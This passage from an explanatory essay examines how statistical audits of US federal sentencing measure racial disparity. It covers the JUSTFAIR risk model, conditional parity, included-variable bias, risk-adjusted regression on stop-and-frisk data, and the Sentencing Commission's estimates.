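The second model, the risk model, estimates the chance of a flag from Z alone. It is a logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a defendant and converts the total into a probability. The team fitted it with LASSO, a technique that penalises large weights and so reduces many to exactly zero. They chose the strength of the penalty by repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the training cases and testing its predictions on the remaining tenth.

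The team measured the model's success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen flagged sentence a higher risk than a randomly chosen unflagged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The risk model scored 0.64 on the test cases, the bottom of the 0.64 to 0.70 range that counts as "good" under a common standard for criminal justice tools. COMPAS receives the same grade. When the team flagged the top 20% or 25% of sentences instead of the top 10%, the AUC fell to 0.63, which counts as "fair".

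Meyer and colleagues also ranked the test cases by predicted risk and divided them into fifths of about 2,220 people. Those in the top fifth were about four times as likely to have an especially lengthy sentence as those in the bottom fifth, and about twice as likely as the average defendant. Since the average was 6%, the rates were roughly 12% at the top and 3% at the bottom, so about 88% of even the highest-risk group did not receive an especially lengthy sentence. Meyer and colleagues report that the largest standard error of these proportions is 0.0001, but for groups of this size it should be nearer 0.007. The gap between top and bottom is far too large for this to matter, though neighbouring fifths may be harder to tell apart than the reported error suggests.

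The weights show which factors the predictions depended on. For each factor, the next table shows how the weight furthest from zero would change the chance of being flagged for a defendant whose chance is otherwise 6%.

| Factor in Z | Weight | A 6% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| District | 0.817 | 12.6% |
| Whether the Commission received the indictment | 0.808 | 12.5% |
| How the case ended | 0.253 | 7.6% |
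| Defendant's race | 0.191 | 7.2% |
| Party of the appointing president | 0.005 | 6.0% |
| Plea agreement, month, age, citizenship | 0 | 6.0% |
| Detention before sentencing | −0.352 | 4.3% |
| Whether the Commission received the presentence report | −0.56 | 3.5% |

Each weight belongs to one category of its factor, such as one district or one race, but the published table doesn't name the category. The party of the president who appointed the judge mattered slightly more in combination with the circuit, where the weights ran from −0.195 to 0.173. The judge's race and sex had weights of zero. Information about judges therefore contributed little to the predictions, although JUSTFAIR was built to provide it and left out whole districts as a result.

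### Why prediction is not proof of discrimination

An AUC above 0.5 shows that something in Z goes together with long sentences. It doesn't identify what, or explain the connection.

Suppose half the defendants in a court system belong to group A and half to group B. In a certain kind of case, group A's sentences average 60 months with a standard deviation of 12, and judges add 2.5 months to every group B sentence. A sentence-length model that leaves out group will flag about 12% of group B and 8% of group A. A risk model that uses only each person's group will have an AUC of about 0.55.

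In another hypothetical system, judges ignore group completely, but half the cases come from districts where the model flags 9% of sentences and half from districts where it flags 3%. The harsher districts have had many fentanyl deaths, so their judges punish dealers more heavily, which the law may allow. A risk model that uses only the district will have an AUC of about 0.63, which is higher than the AUC for the system that discriminates.

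Relevant facts that are missing from X cause the same confusion. Meyer and colleagues do not list cooperation with prosecutors among the relevant factors, although it is plainly meant to shorten sentences under the law. Without that fact, a sentence-length model cannot distinguish the two couriers described earlier, so it predicts the same sentence for both, somewhere between their actual ones, and the courier who did not testify looks over-punished. If prosecutors in some districts reward cooperation more often than in others, the district will help to predict the flags even if every judge has followed the law. The team concedes that judges know things the data omit, including what they learn during a trial and the full details of a criminal record.

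The weight on race is no more conclusive. LASSO shrinks weights by design, and when two factors overlap, as race and district do, it can assign most of their shared effect to one of them. The 0.191 is therefore not an estimate of how much race adds to the risk, and a weight of zero would not have shown that race had no effect. A low AUC would not have shown that the courts were unbiased either, because the recorded offence level and criminal history may themselves reflect bias, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge.

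### Pleas, missing documents and a deleted predictor

Some of the sorting decisions affect what the results can mean. The plea agreement is in Z, but the credit for accepting responsibility is in X, and people who plead guilty usually get that credit while people who go to trial seldom do. For the man with the pistol, the three-level credit lowered the range from 63–78 months to 46–57. The sentence-length model accounts for that reduction, and for any charges the prosecutor dropped as part of a deal, before the risk model processes the case. The weight of zero on the plea agreement therefore shows only that the variable did not improve the predictions once the model had counted these benefits, not that plea deals make no difference to sentences. Whether plea deals should affect sentences is a separate legal question.

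The variable also mixes several kinds of information. According to Syckes (2020), in *The Significance of [SOURCES]*, a research note on how the Commission's staff reconcile conflicting court documents, it records whether the Commission received a written agreement, with extra codes for oral agreements, guilty pleas without any agreement, and trials.

That note is also relevant to the other document variables in Z, which may reflect legally relevant facts even though a missing form is not itself a reason for a longer sentence. Syckes explains that in border districts, defendants who take "fast track" deals, which offer leniency for a quick guilty plea, often waive the presentence report. A missing report can therefore be a sign of a deal that lawfully shortened the sentence. The two document variables with weights in the table are among the model's strongest predictors, so some of its accuracy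 may come from legally relevant facts captured by variables classed as irrelevant.

Missing values could have a similar effect. The team labelled blank entries in categories such as education "unknown", and entered zero where the number of levels for some enhancements was blank. Zero is right if the enhancement did not apply to the crime. But the Commission's codebook uses the same symbol for "missing", "indeterminable" and "inapplicable", so the court may have applied an enhancement that the team recorded as zero. Such a case looks less serious than it was, and the sentence looks too long. The harm is limited, because Commission staff try to recover missing details from other documents and the final range is often known anyway.

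The team also left out some legally relevant factors, which they don't list, because data on them were missing for a large share of cases and including them would have shrunk the dataset considerably. So their list of relevant factors depends on record-keeping as well as on law.

After fitting the risk model, the team noticed that it included a predictor they had believed from the start was unrelated to unjustified disparities, and they removed it. They did this before looking at the weights, so they can't have been choosing the result they preferred. The AUC stayed about the same, but that is weak reassurance, because the weights can change as other factors in Z compensate for the deleted one. The paper doesn't name the predictor, so readers can't judge whether they would have removed it too.

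### Ordinary practice as the standard

The sentence-length model compares each sentence with those federal judges usually impose. Meyer and colleagues admit that this treats current practice as more or less reasonable, apart from the most extreme sentences. If every judge doubled every sentence, the averages, spreads and thresholds would also double, so the model would flag the same people, leaving aside the 540-month cap. Similarly, a law that punished one drug far too harshly would produce no extra flags as long as judges applied it evenly.

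Other standards would give very different answers. *What if Algorithms Worked For Accused People, Instead of Against Them?* (Horowitz, Lum and colleagues, 2022), an American Civil Liberties Union article, points out that Norway caps sentences for most crimes at 21 years and Portugal at 25. A critic could equally object that the model is too hard on judges, since it treats any long sentence it can't explain as suspect. The usual practice of the same courts is a defensible standard for an audit of unequal treatment, which tests whether like cases are treated alike. It can't support the broader claim that a sentence is just, but the label "especially lengthy" encourages that reading.

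The team calls its top 10% cut-off arbitrary and describes such thresholds as policy decisions. Reducing each sentence to flagged or unflagged also discards information, since a sentence one month over the threshold counts the same as one ten years over. The team did this to imitate ordinary risk assessment tools, which usually predict a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest.

### What the model was for

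Meyer and colleagues imitated the tools that courts already use on defendants, both to give defendants and their lawyers a similar tool and to show how many decisions such a tool contains. Most of the weaknesses they list have counterparts in ordinary tools, although those tools don't need a first model to construct the outcome they predict. A bail tool that counts missed court dates rarely records whether the person fled or couldn't get time off work, just as their model lacks the details of plea bargains. A tool that predicts rearrest uses arrest as a measure of crime, just as theirs uses deviation from average practice as a measure of how excessive a sentence is. They hoped that anyone who rejected their model for these reasons would apply the same objections to the tools that score defendants.

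The argument makes a strong case for consistency, but it doesn't show that the lists are correct. Someone could accept it completely and conclude that neither kind of tool is good enough to use. Horowitz seems to have been open to that conclusion. He told the trade magazine Government Technology, "We're not so sure that this algorithm will or should be used," and added that judges may not welcome being told that they are likely to be biased. The model was then a prototype, and he was asking public defenders whether it would help them or they needed something else.

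The model would need refitting by 2026 in any case. The team warned that changes to the guidelines would make its predictions less accurate, and the Commission has since made the amendments described earlier. X includes the manual's year, but the model was fitted to sentences from 2016 and 2017, so it can't account for the effects of later editions.

### Other lines through the same data

Later studies of JUSTFAIR have classified the variables differently, most clearly in their treatment of the district. *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges* (Goldrosen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) analysed 380,000 sentences from 2006 to 2019. After adjustment for case characteristics and district, White defendants' sentences were on average 13% shorter than Black defendants' and 19% shorter than Hispanic defendants'. The researchers thus controlled for district,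 which Meyer and colleagues had classed as legally irrelevant. Two of JUSTFAIR's makers also worked on a 2023 study of racial disparity that focused on the districts themselves, and its data are in the QSIDE Institute's *Federal Criminal Sentencing dataset*.

These choices suit different questions. Goldrosen and colleagues wanted to compare judges, and a judge in a harsh district shouldn't look prejudiced because of local practice. But adjusting for the district removes any part of the racial gap that arises because Black or Hispanic defendants more often face courts that sentence everyone severely. The 13% and 19% describe differences between defendants in the same district, while the model by Meyer and colleagues includes a severe district among the risks a defendant faces.

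## How the choice of relevant factors changes the measured disparity

Every fairness measure that compares similar defendants depends on choices like the one about court districts. An auditor has to choose the relevant factors before calculating a disparity, and two careful auditors who choose different factors can report very different disparities.

### Equal outcomes at equal values of the relevant factors

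Computer scientists have a formula for this idea, which they call conditional statistical parity. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, state it for a rule that decides who stays in jail before trial:

E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

Here X is everything on record about a defendant, and d(X) is the probability that the rule detains that person. g(X) is the defendant's group, such as race, and ℓ(X) is the part of the record that someone has declared legitimate. E is the average over everyone who shares the values after the bar. The left side is therefore the detention rate for one racial group among people with the same legitimate factors, and the right side is the rate for everyone with those factors. If the number of prior convictions is the only legitimate factor, the rule must detain Black and white defendants with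 two convictions at the same rate, and the same holds for every other number of convictions. In an audit of sentences, d(X) is instead the sentence in months.

If no factors count as legitimate, the formula reduces to statistical parity, also called demographic parity, which requires E[d(X) | g(X)] = E[d(X)]. Every group must have the same average outcome, regardless of what its members did. If every recorded fact except race counts as legitimate, the formula compares people only with others whose records are identical apart from race, and any rule that ignores race satisfies it.

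Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured how much the choice of legally relevant factors matters, using data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They estimated each person's chance of being arrested for a violent crime within two years and compared rules that would each detain 30% of the defendants. Detaining the riskiest 30% meant detaining 40% of the Black defendants and 18% of the white ones. Statistical parity requires equal detention rates, and the safest rule that satisfied it led to an estimated 9% more violent crime by released defendants. When the researchers treated one factor as legally relevant, the number of prior convictions grouped into four bands, the increase fell to 4%. If they had treated every factor as relevant, the increase would have been zero, because the parity condition would no longer have constrained the rule.

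A longer list of legitimate factors also leaves fewer people to compare. A conditional gap has to be measured at every level of those factors, as *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) points out. The federal sentencing grid has 258 boxes and the country has 94 federal districts, for a total of 24,252 combinations. The 66,662 people sentenced in fiscal year 2025 would average fewer than three per combination, even before they were sorted by type of crime or race. If judges respond to race itself, a gap can remain after an auditor controls for many factors, but only until those factors include enough proxies to reveal the defendant's race. An auditor who keeps adding factors will eventually find almost no gap, either because the factors account for it or because no comparable people are left.

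### A firearm enhancement

In a hypothetical example, a court sentences 100 Black and 100 white defendants for the same crime. The usual sentence is 24 months, and a firearm enhancement always raises it to 48 months. The court applies the enhancement to 50 of the Black defendants and 25 of the white ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the enhancement | 50 people, 48 months | 25 people, 48 months | 0 |
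| Without it | 50 people, 24 months | 75 people, 24 months | 0 |
| Everyone | 36 months | 30 months | 6 months |

The raw gap in sentence length is six months, but it is zero among defendants with the same enhancement status. This court therefore fails statistical parity by six months, and it satisfies conditional parity exactly if the enhancement counts as a legally relevant factor.

The table doesn't show which figure is the fair one, because that depends on who actually had a gun. If the court's findings were all accurate, the six months reflect conduct. If only 40 of the Black defendants had guns and the court was wrong about the other ten, the Black average would have been 33.6 months with accurate findings, so the errors account for 2.4 of the six months. If only 15 had guns, the accurate average would have been 27.6 months, which is below the white average, and the errors would have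 added 8.4 months, more than the raw gap. The sentencing records would look the same in all these cases. An auditor would need evidence from outside them, such as police reports or a second look at the files, to learn whether adjusting for the enhancement had removed part of the discrimination under study (an error known as post-treatment bias).

Even if the findings are accurate, people can disagree about whether carrying a gun deserves a doubled sentence. A critic of the enhancement could accept every finding and still consider the six months unfair to Black defendants.

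### Explained gaps and similar people

In 2013 the computer scientists Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders tried to split a gap between groups into an "explainable" part and an illegal part. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents their approach as a source of conditional parity. All six months are explainable if the enhancement is the explanatory factor, and none are if it is left out. In the cocaine court described earlier, where offence level was the legitimate factor, about five of the 7.7 months are explainable and about two and a half are not.

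The three also proposed a way to correct decisions, called "local massaging". As Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe it, the procedure sorts people into layers by the legitimate factors, then changes decisions within each layer until the groups have equal rates, keeping the layer's total the same. If a court detains 40 of 100 Black defendants with one earlier conviction and 20 of 100 white ones, the corrected figures are 30 and 30. The procedure doesn't change differences between layers, so if a larger share of Black defendants has five earlier convictions, Black defendants still go to jail more often overall.

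A factor can account for a gap arithmetically without justifying it, so "explainable" is a generous word for such a gap. A decision-maker who controls the list of factors can also make a gap disappear by adding to the list. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns of this kind of gaming and recommends that experts in the field or in the law choose the factors. *The Fairness Field Guide* accepts factors that either ethics or law can justify, which could produce two different lists for sentencing.

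Adjusting for a factor can also reverse a gap, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose a court sentences 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and applies an enhancement to 25 of the Black defendants and 50 of the white ones. Without the enhancement, Black defendants average 26 months and white defendants 24. With it, they average 50 and 48. Overall, Black defendants average 32 months and white defendants 36, so the raw gap is four months in favor of Black defendants, even though they receive sentences two months longer on average both with and without the enhancement.

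Individual fairness, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires that similar people receive similar outcomes, without reference to groups. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally as a rule that the distance between two people's outcomes may not exceed the distance between the people themselves. Someone has to choose the scale for measuring the distance between people. Take two men from the invented court who differ only in the firearm enhancement. If the scale ignores guns, the distance between the men is zero and a 24-month difference in their sentences breaks the rule. If a gun counts for 24 months on the scale, the sentences comply. Choosing the scale therefore requires the same decision about which factors are relevant.

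Nguyen and colleagues connect individual fairness to the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court in 1920 read as requiring that "all persons similarly situated" be treated alike. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court required defendants who alleged racially selective prosecution to show that prosecutors had not prosecuted similarly situated people of another race. Neither ruling gives a general way to measure how similar two people are. Nguyen and colleagues found that the statutes and regulations on risk tools often specify which inputs a tool may use, or require some equality between groups, but do not address individual fairness.

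Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) show how the choice of relevant factors determines which fairness measure applies. They divide a person's attributes into desert, which can justify a different outcome, and circumstance, which cannot. They consider a policy fair if people with equal desert face the same spread of outcomes whatever their circumstances. Many familiar measures then differ only in what counts as desert. If everyone is equally deserving, the rule is statistical parity. If desert means whether the person actually reoffends, the rule is equalised odds, which requires a prediction tool to make each kind of error equally often in every group. They think people affected by the decisions should help draw the line between desert and circumstance, and they used a survey to show how fairness measures could be built from those people's judgments.

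### Too few factors and too many

Omitted-variable bias arises when an audit leaves out a relevant factor, as the federal model left out cooperation with prosecutors. If one group cooperates more often, its shorter sentences look like favouritism. Included-variable bias arises when an audit adjusts for a factor that doesn't justify different treatment. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named it, and Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, argue that it matters as much as omitted-variable bias but gets far less attention.

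In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company promoted only workers with a high school diploma, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well and held the policy illegal, whatever the company's motive. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have shown no racial disparity, because workers with the same education had the same chances.

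*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, uses a model of employee promotions to show how the measured racial gap depends on which factors an analyst adjusts for. In the model, half the employees are Black and half have diplomas, and the correlation between being Black and having a diploma is ρ. Employees without a diploma are never promoted, and for those with one, the chance of promotion rises with experience. Using the same data, an analyst who adjusts for experience and diploma finds no racial gap, while an analyst who adjusts for experience alone finds a gap of ρ/2. If ρ is −0.4, then 30% of the Black employees and 70% of the white ones have diplomas, their promotion rates are 15% and 35%, and the gap is 20 percentage points.

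The *Griggs* ruling rests on the doctrine of disparate impact, which forbids policies that burden a group without justification, even when nobody intended harm. In federal law, the doctrine comes from statutes on matters such as employment and housing that don't cover criminal sentences, so an auditor of a sentencing tool can't assume that a court would apply it. But the statistical problem is the same in both settings, since anyone who doubts that a firearm enhancement serves a purpose of punishment sees it much as the Court saw the diploma requirement.

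Leaving out every doubtful factor doesn't solve the problem, since most factors carry some legitimate information. A postcode, for example, may be a proxy for race but may also help predict whether a borrower will repay. Ayres suggested keeping such factors in the regression but capping their weight at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues object that any particular cap is hard to defend in practice.

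### Adjusting for risk

Jung and colleagues' solution, risk-adjusted regression, replaces the list of factors with a single number, each person's estimated risk. They developed it on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2011, and asked whether officers frisked people of different races equally often when those people were equally likely to be carrying a weapon.

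The method has three steps. The analyst first estimates each person's risk, here the probability that a frisk would find a weapon, from every recorded fact, including race. Only frisked people reveal whether they had a weapon, so the model learns from them and then scores everyone. The next step is a regression of the decision on group and estimated risk alone:

log-odds of a frisk = θ(group) + g(risk)

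The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The function g allows for different ways officers might respond to risk, and θ(group) measures how much more often they frisk one group than another at the same risk. A fact such as the neighbourhood now counts only to the extent that it helps predict whether someone has a weapon. Finally, the analyst assumes that officers noticed something missing from the records, such as nervous answers, and calculates how much it could change the result.

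Jung and colleagues estimated risk from about a million stops in 2008 and 2009, then measured disparities in the 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The size of the disparity depended heavily on what the researchers adjusted for.

| What the analysis adjusts for | Odds of a frisk, Black against white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic against white |
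|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times | About 1.7 times |
| Every fact recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of a weapon | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

The usual regression, which adjusts for every available fact, gives the smallest disparity because officers recorded some of those facts, such as "furtive movements", more often for some races, even though they hardly predicted a weapon. The risk-adjusted disparity is larger than the raw one because the stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed, with an average estimated risk of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. The invented court where only 15 Black defendants had guns shows the same pattern.

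The team also built artificial stops in which the chance of a frisk didn't depend on race. The regression that included every fact correctly found almost no racial difference, while the true risk-adjusted disparities were 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. Both analyses can be correct because the full regression tests whether officers respond to race, while the risk-adjusted one tests whether a group is frisked more than its risk of carrying a weapon justifies.

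The test of the New York result assumed that the unrecorded fact could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and could be as common or as rare as necessary in each racial group. Even then, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were frisked more often than equally risky white pedestrians. The later version of the paper uses a different test, which allows for a given average error in the risk estimates. In the precincts where almost everyone stopped was non-white, an average error of 0.7 percentage points could have been enough to reverse the disparity. That error is small in absolute terms but large relative to the average risk of about 2%, and the finding is less secure in those precincts.

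Even when an analyst summarizes risk in a single number, the disparity between groups can vary with the level of risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black ones, but frisked high-risk Black pedestrians more often than high-risk Hispanic ones. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how the analyst averages over levels of risk. The same problem arises with conditional parity whenever a court is harsher to one group for minor crimes and to another for serious ones.

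The method is poorly suited to sentencing. A frisk has one lawful purpose, to protect the officer, and a measurable result, whereas a sentence has several purposes, only some of which concern the future. Suppose an elderly man who killed his wife and a young shoplifter are equally likely to reoffend. An audit that adjusted only for risk would find the killer's longer sentence unjustified. Jung and colleagues allow the analyst to add legitimate factors other than risk, but warn that this can reintroduce included-variable bias. For a sentence, those factors would have to include the seriousness of the crime, and the auditor would again have to decide whether the firearm enhancement belongs with it.

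The risk estimate also carries over any flaw in the outcome data. Officers who frisk someone usually find out whether the person has a weapon, but nobody observes all reoffending, so risk models for courts learn from rearrest. Suppose 40% of the released people in each of two groups reoffend, and police rearrest 30% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B. The rearrest rates are then 12% and 24%. A model trained on rearrest estimates group B's risk as twice group A's, and a judge who detains more of group B for that reason shows no risk-adjusted disparity.

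*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a model can look fair as a predictor of rearrest but be unfair as a predictor of reoffending. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending, dropping a predictor can improve the estimate of reoffending. For example, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood makes a person more likely to be rearrested but not necessarily more likely to commit a crime. This is a problem for risk adjustment because its first step uses every recorded fact.

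Restricting the outcome to violent crime may reduce the racial bias that comes from using arrests to measure offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports Beck and Blumstein's conclusion that arrests for violent offences come close to a racially unbiased measure of who commits them. But few people are rearrested for violence, which makes it hard to train a model on those cases (*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, 2026).

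### A "typical" judge and a "fair" judge

Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, tried to measure disparity by comparing two models trained on narcotics and theft cases from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The "typical judge" model is fitted to the courts' decisions. The "fair judge" model is fitted the same way, but with an added fairness condition. If the typical judge's decisions differ between demographic groups and the fairness condition removes the difference, they treat this as a measure of bias in the data.

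The study examines whether a defendant received a "free bond", meaning release before trial without payment, and whether the charge became less serious between the start and the end of the case. It uses yes-or-no decisions because the standard fairness measures assume them, so it doesn't cover sentence length. After filtering, the data for each decision contained about 35,000 narcotics cases and 12,000 to 13,000 theft cases, all with Black or white defendants.

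The team trained a separate fair judge for each of three fairness concepts. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equalised odds requires equal rates among defendants who actually received the favourable decision, and also among those who did not. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among those who received it. The table shows the gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, in percentage points, for logistic regression, the simpler of the team's two kinds of model.

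| Decision | Typical judge | Fair judge: demographic parity | Fair judge: equalised odds | Fair judge: equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge reduction, narcotics | 6.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Charge reduction, theft | 12.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Free bond, narcotics | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Free bond, theft | 10.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The conditions narrow the gaps the team designed them to narrow, but they can widen others. For narcotics charges, demographic parity nearly removed the overall gap, but among defendants whose charges the prosecution had reduced, the gap between groups grew from 1.4 points to 9.1. The typical judge's results also depend on the kind of model used. With the team's other kind of model, which combines many small decision trees, the typical judge's gap for free bonds in theft cases was 2.6 points instead of 10.3.

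The figures are hard to interpret as racial disparities because the results don't separate race from sex. In the court records themselves, 62% of Black men and 64% of white men received free bonds, compared with 49% of Black women and 53% of white women. The difference between the sexes is several times the difference between the races.

Sargent and Weber got their best results from equalised odds combined with "balancing", which means randomly discarding cases until favourable and unfavourable decisions are equally common. They conclude that the large number of Black men in the data contributes to the bias. But balancing doesn't equalise the sizes of the demographic groups, so it doesn't directly test that explanation.

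The larger problem is that the comparison applies no legal test of relevance. The models use seven facts, which the team picked largely because they were not strongly correlated with each other. These include the judge and the police agency but not criminal record. Demographic parity doesn't adjust even for the seriousness of the charge, so the only legitimate factor it takes into account is the split between narcotics and theft. Equalised odds and equal opportunity treat the court's own decision as the legitimate factor. A model that copied every ruling of a prejudiced court would therefore pass both, because it would make no errors in any group.

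## Charges and offence levels set by prosecutors and judges

An audit is similarly circular when it adjusts for a legally relevant factor that the people being audited decide. The invented court gave the 24-month firearm enhancement to 50 of 100 Black defendants and 25 of 100 white defendants. Those enhancements may have been warranted, or judges may have been quicker to conclude that a gun was involved when the defendant was Black. An auditor who adjusts for the enhancement relies on the court's own findings.

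Federal sentencing involves many discretionary legal factors, including remorse and the defendant's role in the crime. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a judge can easily misread remorse because people from different cultures show it differently.

Prosecutors choose charges before judges decide sentences. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, Rehavi and Starr (2014) give the example of police finding a gun in the car a burglar used. The prosecutor may allege that the burglary was a "crime of violence" and that the burglar carried the gun during and in relation to it. A conviction on that charge adds a mandatory five years to the burglary sentence. A lenient prosecutor might "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary.

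The guideline range for the man with the cocaine and the pistol, 46 to 57 months, also depended on what the prosecutor charged. If the prosecutor had charged the gun separately, the guideline increase for the pistol would not have applied, but the man would have faced 60 months on top of the drug sentence, for a total of 97 to 106 months.

According to Rehavi and Starr, about 97% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and in about 85% of the cases they studied, the main charge at the end was the one the prosecutor first filed. Most federal judges report that they usually accept a version of the facts that both sides have agreed on. Much of what appears in the data as a judge's finding was therefore first negotiated by the prosecution and defence.

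### Why such a factor both confounds and mediates

In a causal diagram, which statisticians call a directed acyclic graph, an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects the second. No chain of arrows leads back to its start. In the firearm example, three chains connect race to the sentence.

| Chain | What happens along it |
|---|---|
| race → conduct → enhancement → sentence | One group carries guns more often and so receives more enhancements |
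| race → officials' bias → enhancement → sentence | Officials find guns more readily in one group's cases |
| race → officials' bias → sentence | Judges give one group longer sentences even when the findings are the same |

The arrow from race to conduct stands for all the circumstances, such as poverty, that can make racial groups differ in what they do. It doesn't mean that race makes anyone commit crimes.

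An auditor looking for discrimination wants to measure the two chains that pass through officials' bias and exclude the one that passes through conduct. Nobody can observe the bias, so the auditor uses race as a proxy. The conduct chain then confounds the comparison, because it can produce longer sentences for one group even if no official is biased. Adjusting for the enhancement removes this confounding. But the enhancement is also a mediator, a step through which bias affects the sentence, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure. This loss is called post-treatment bias. No ordinary adjustment can block the conduct chain at the enhancement without also blocking the bias chain there.

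Suppose that judges in the invented court also add one month to every Black defendant's sentence, and that all 25 enhancements for white defendants were correct. The table shows how the amount of discrimination depends on how many of the 50 Black defendants with the enhancement really had guns.

| Black defendants who really had guns | Months due to discrimination, on average | Gap without adjusting | Gap after adjusting |
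|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 7 | 1 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 9.4 | 7 | 1 |

The auditor finds an unadjusted gap of seven months and an adjusted gap of one month in every row. The unadjusted figure is too high if Black defendants carried guns more often than white defendants, and too low if they carried them less often. The adjusted figure is right only if every finding was accurate.

Adjusting can even make discrimination look like favouritism. In the case where 40 of the 50 had guns, without the extra month, suppose the judges privately doubt the claims against the other ten and give them 36 months instead of 48. Black defendants with the enhancement now average 45.6 months and white defendants 48, so the court looks lenient to Black defendants, even though ten of them are serving 12 months too many. Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a factor with two causes, and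 comparing people who share its value creates a link between those causes. Here both a real gun and an official's bias can lead to the enhancement, so among people who have it, Black defendants are less likely to have had a gun. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen with traits such as age, and recommend adjusting for those traits as well.

### The dispute over the baseline

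Researchers disagree about which measure of conduct to use. Many criminologists, and the Sentencing Commission, adjust for the presumptive sentence, which is usually the bottom of the guideline range after all adjustments. Many economists adjust only for an earlier measure, such as the base offence level or the arrest offence. Both groups want to compare people who did the same thing and have the same criminal record, but they need a substitute for conduct because no dataset shows what people actually did.

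Some criminologists argue that audits should adjust for the final offence level because the law treats the leader of a drug ring as more blameworthy than a courier. The final level reflects that difference but the base level does not, so an auditor who adjusts only for the base level compares leaders with couriers, which is omitted-variable bias. These criminologists are right about the law, but their argument also assumes that officials identify leaders and couriers equally accurately in every group.

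Economists question whether charges and offence levels are set evenhandedly, because prosecutors and judges know how a charge or finding will affect the sentence and may be more lenient with some defendants than with others. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) criticised studies of *Booker* for adjusting for the presumptive sentence, which excludes any disparity that arose in charging, plea bargaining or fact-finding. Starr made the same criticism of studies of men and women in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, and found that most of the sentencing gap arises at those stages.

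The economists' argument also assumes that the earlier measure is less affected by officials' discretion and is detailed enough. The base offence level still partly reflects that discretion, because it depends on the crime of conviction, which the prosecutor chose, and on some findings by the judge. Rehavi and Starr therefore used the arrest offence. But police officers have discretion too, and an arrest code leaves out much of what happened.

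Some of the disagreement is about what to audit. Adjusting for the guideline range is appropriate for testing whether judges stick to it equally often for every group, though Rehavi and Starr object that this misses part of the judge's own contribution, because judges also make findings that determine the range. The range is the wrong baseline for testing whether two men who did the same thing serve the same time, unless officials calculated it evenhandedly. Determining whether they did takes evidence about how officials make those decisions, and the best federal evidence concerns prosecutors.

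### The Sentencing Commission's estimates

The U.S. Sentencing Commission has reported on demographic gaps in sentencing since 2006. According to its 2017 report, an earlier analysis found that Black men received longer sentences than white men and that the gap was growing. For fiscal years 2012 to 2016, the Commission estimated the gap at 19.1% after adjusting for the presumptive sentence, the type of offence, any mandatory minimum, departures from the range and several personal traits (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2017).

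The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Its main change from the earlier reports was to analyze the decision to imprison someone separately from the length of the prison term. The Commission estimated the odds of receiving probation alone for the 229,444 people legally eligible for probation. To compare sentence lengths, it excluded everyone who received only probation and compared the prison terms of the rest.

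| Compared with white men | All sentences together | Odds of probation only | Length of prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 13.4% longer | 23.4% lower | 4.7% longer |
| Hispanic men | 11.2% longer | 26.6% lower | 1.9% longer |

Only about 6% of federal sentences were probation, but the Commission concluded that most of the gap came from the decision whether to imprison. A gap can also reverse when the analysis covers only people sent to prison. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8% longer than white women's among all sentenced women, but 5.9% shorter among women who went to prison.

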